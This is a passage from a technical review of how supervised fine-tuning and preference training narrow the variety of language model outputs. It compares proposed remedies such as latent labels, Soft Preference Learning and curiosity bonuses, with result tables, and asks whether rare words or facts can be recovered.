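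Their own figures also include exceptions. When the Think model answered without reasoning, its Vendi score for summaries of Reddit posts rose from 2.2 to 3.0, compared with 4.2 for the base model. For longer news summaries, it rose from 1.6 to 2.3, compared with 3.2. Both increases recovered about 40% of the diversity lost relative to the base model. The news summaries also became much worse, so some of the extra variety may have come from errors.

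Karouzos and colleagues rely on Verine and colleagues for evidence about temperature, but that work did not measure how much changing the temperature reverses the loss from tuning. In experiments by Yun and colleagues, removing the chat template at inference made answers more varied, but it too lowered their quality.

The evidence therefore supports only a narrower claim, that a chat model answering one request at a time strongly favours a few answers and that switching off its reasoning doesn't generally change this. The preference is in the weights, but so are many of the answers the model rarely gives, and asking for a list can bring out some of them. Dierking and colleagues found that recognition training restored lost steerability, which also suggests that a narrow default can coexist with a wider range.

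Some methods get the missing variety from the base model. Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) proposed conformative decoding, which uses the base model to guide the chat model's choice of words. Kang and colleagues had a chat model choose among comments that its base model had written, which kept most of the base model's variety. These methods can be useful to anyone who has both models. They show that the base model has the range, but not whether the chat model has kept it.

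### Keeping the range during supervised fine-tuning

Verine and colleagues also changed the training. Ordinary SFT keeps raising the probability of every token in the example answers. One of their alternatives stops raising it for tokens that are already above a threshold. The table shows precision and recall for stories, in per cent.

| Model | Precision, ordinary SFT | Precision, new method | Recall, ordinary SFT | Recall, new method |
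|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 1B | 81.4 | 81.3 | 8.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.4 | 59.9 | 8.1 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned on instructions | 83.3 | 57.1 | 4.4 | 26.9 |

Recall rose in all three models. The Olmo model lost almost no precision, but the two Llama models lost a lot, which means that much of their extra output was less plausible as human writing. Verine and colleagues also found that training with their new methods could be less stable.

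Springer and colleagues' labels, introduced earlier, kept more of the base model's range with a smaller measured trade-off. Another model writes the labels for the training text. For a passage about a woman leaving for the city, they include "family relationships" as the topic and "departure" as the action. The model being trained learns to choose labels during pretraining. During SFT, it sees the labels for each example answer but is scored only on the answer, so SFT teaches it only to write answers that match the labels. In 0.3% of examples, it also practises the format of the labels, though not their content.

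In mathematical terms, the method splits the probability of an answer into two parts:

P(answer | request) = Σ R(labels | request) × Q(answer | request, labels)

The sum runs over all possible sets of labels. R determines what the answer is about, and Q determines how the model writes it. Ordinary SFT changes both, so training on a narrow set of examples narrows R. The new method trains only Q directly, but R can still drift because both parts use the same weights.

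The table below shows the average entropy of eight story features, in bits. The last column shows how much of the entropy lost in ordinary SFT was preserved by using the labels, as a share of that loss. The loss is measured against a base model with ordinary pretraining.

| Parameters | Ordinary SFT | Trained with labels, labels skipped | Trained with labels, labels used | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
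| 0.6 billion | 6.86 | 6.26 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 6.64 | 6.48 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 6.88 | 7.01 | 8.30 | 85% |

The two middle columns come from the same trained models. When a model wrote the story without first generating labels, its variety fell to about the level of ordinary SFT or below. When it generated the labels first, most of the variety came back. This is strong evidence that a wider range can be present in the weights but hard to reach without the labels, although it comes from specially trained models.

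The labels had little effect on standard tests. Average accuracy on reasoning and knowledge questions was within 1.4 percentage points of ordinary SFT. On school maths problems, the largest model scored 36.4% with labels and 35.4% without. When stories were matched for quality, as rated by another model, the labelled models' stories were also more varied. Some were still clumsy, such as one that begins with a startling change in the air and moves on to soaring crime and a decline "in the medical field".

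Developers can't use the method to repair an existing chat model. When Springer and colleagues used labels only during SFT, on models with ordinary pretraining, variety stayed close to that of ordinary SFT. The experiments also left out preference training, which might narrow the choice of labels. One model, Qwen3 30B, both wrote the training labels and labelled the finished stories for scoring, so the measured gain may be largest in the features this model tends to label.

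### Keeping the range during preference training

Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, separates the two parts of the KL penalty. Developers can then reward variety without also pushing the model towards the starting model's likely answers. It maximises

J = Σ P(y) × r(y) + α × (entropy of P) + β × Σ P(y) × log P₀(y)

where α is the weight on variety and β the weight on staying close to the starting model. The solution is

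P\*(y) ∝ P₀(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

If α equals β, this is ordinary RLHF. In the earlier example, 60% of people prefer A, and the starting model gives A and B equal probability. Ordinary RLHF with a β of 0.1 makes the model choose A about 98% of the time. Raising α to 0.2 would lower that to about 88%, and raising it to 1 would match the 60/40 split.

The method also helps answers that were already rare in the starting model. If a model is 20 times as likely to solve a problem with algebra as with a diagram, ordinary RLHF keeps that ratio when both solutions earn the same reward. With α twice as large as β, the ratio falls to the square root of 20, or about 4.5.

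The effect is like raising the temperature of whole answers instead of single tokens. Raising the ordinary temperature boosts any unlikely token, including one that leads into nonsense, while raising a whole-answer temperature keeps the answers in the same order of probability. This still has a limit, because bad texts vastly outnumber good ones and their combined probability grows as the temperature rises.

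Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct with DPO and with the new method, then drew 16 answers to each of 500 requests. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. The new method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine combinations, and beat DPO with top-p, top-k and min-p in six of the nine. Quality fell at high settings, but the output never became mostly nonsense.

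The extra variety also helped on the hardest school maths problems. With 128 attempts at each problem, a model trained with the new method beat ordinary DPO by 10% and DPO at a raised temperature by 4%. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. The hard problems were only part of a sample of 200, so the exact gains are uncertain.

Mistral 7B Instruct was already a chat model, so the experiment tested whether preference training has to narrow a model's output further, not whether the new method restores the range that earlier tuning had removed.

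In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) instead added a bonus for unfamiliar text to the RLHF reward. A small extra network predicts the language model's internal state after each new token, and its error sets the size of the bonus. As the network learns to predict a kind of text, the bonus for writing it shrinks. Only tokens other than the model's top choice, about 20% of all tokens, can earn the bonus.

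Sun and colleagues compared models trained with the bonus to ordinary RLHF models and to the SFT models that both started from. The table covers summaries of Reddit posts, with ten answers per prompt at temperature 1. The first two columns of numbers show how much diversity the bonus recovered, as a share of what was lost between SFT and RLHF.

| Model | Recovered, distinct word sequences | Recovered, embedding diversity | Reward, ordinary RLHF | Reward, with bonus |
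|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 37% | 18% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 7B | 8% | 6% | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 8% | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51% | 11% | 3.33 | 3.49 |

On summarization, the bonus didn't lower the reward, but it recovered more variety of wording than of meaning. This makes sense, since an unexpected synonym can earn the bonus without changing the summary's meaning. On general instructions, the bonus recovered between 17% and 48% of the lost embedding diversity, and the reward fell for two of the four models, by at most 0.03. All four models still had less embedding diversity than their SFT versions on both tasks.

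In tests on Gemma 2B, raising the KL weight from 0.05 to 0.075 also increased diversity and lowered the reward, with or without the bonus. This matches the theory but is the opposite of what Kirk and colleagues found.

Karouzos and colleagues also list Diverse Preference Optimization (Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), which builds diversity into preference training. *PRISM* (2026) deals with reinforcement learning on maths and code, where a model that keeps repeating one solution has little else to learn from. It gives the model a controllable way to produce different correct solutions, and reports that this preserves variety during training better than starting reinforcement learning from an ordinary SFT model.

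### Have any remedies restored rare words or facts?

None of these experiments showed that a remedy restored rare words. Sun and colleagues measured distinct word sequences, which can increase when a model rearranges common words. Verine and colleagues' training method comes closer, because it focuses training more on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. But they measured how much of human story writing the model covered, not which words it used.

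Words that a sampling filter removes are a simpler case. They are only hard to reach, because removing the filter makes every word possible again. In the tests by Awad and colleagues, filters restricted vocabulary far more than chat tuning did. However, removing the filter also lets in unsuitable words, and the model may not use the restored rare words well.

For facts, the best evidence is indirect. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, chat models gave over 90% of the possible answers to simple questions when the prompt asked for all of them, so single answers can greatly understate what a model can list. But the paper did not compare these models with base models, and results on simple questions are weak evidence about obscure facts. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that Verbalized Sampling preserved factual accuracy, so the answers contained no more errors, but this does not show that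 they covered more facts.

A study like the one proposed earlier for the Olmo 3 checkpoints could also ask a chat model to list 50 facts about a small town in one reply. If the town's flood appeared as the fortieth item but hardly ever in ordinary descriptions, that would show the model had retained the fact and that asking for a list could elicit it.
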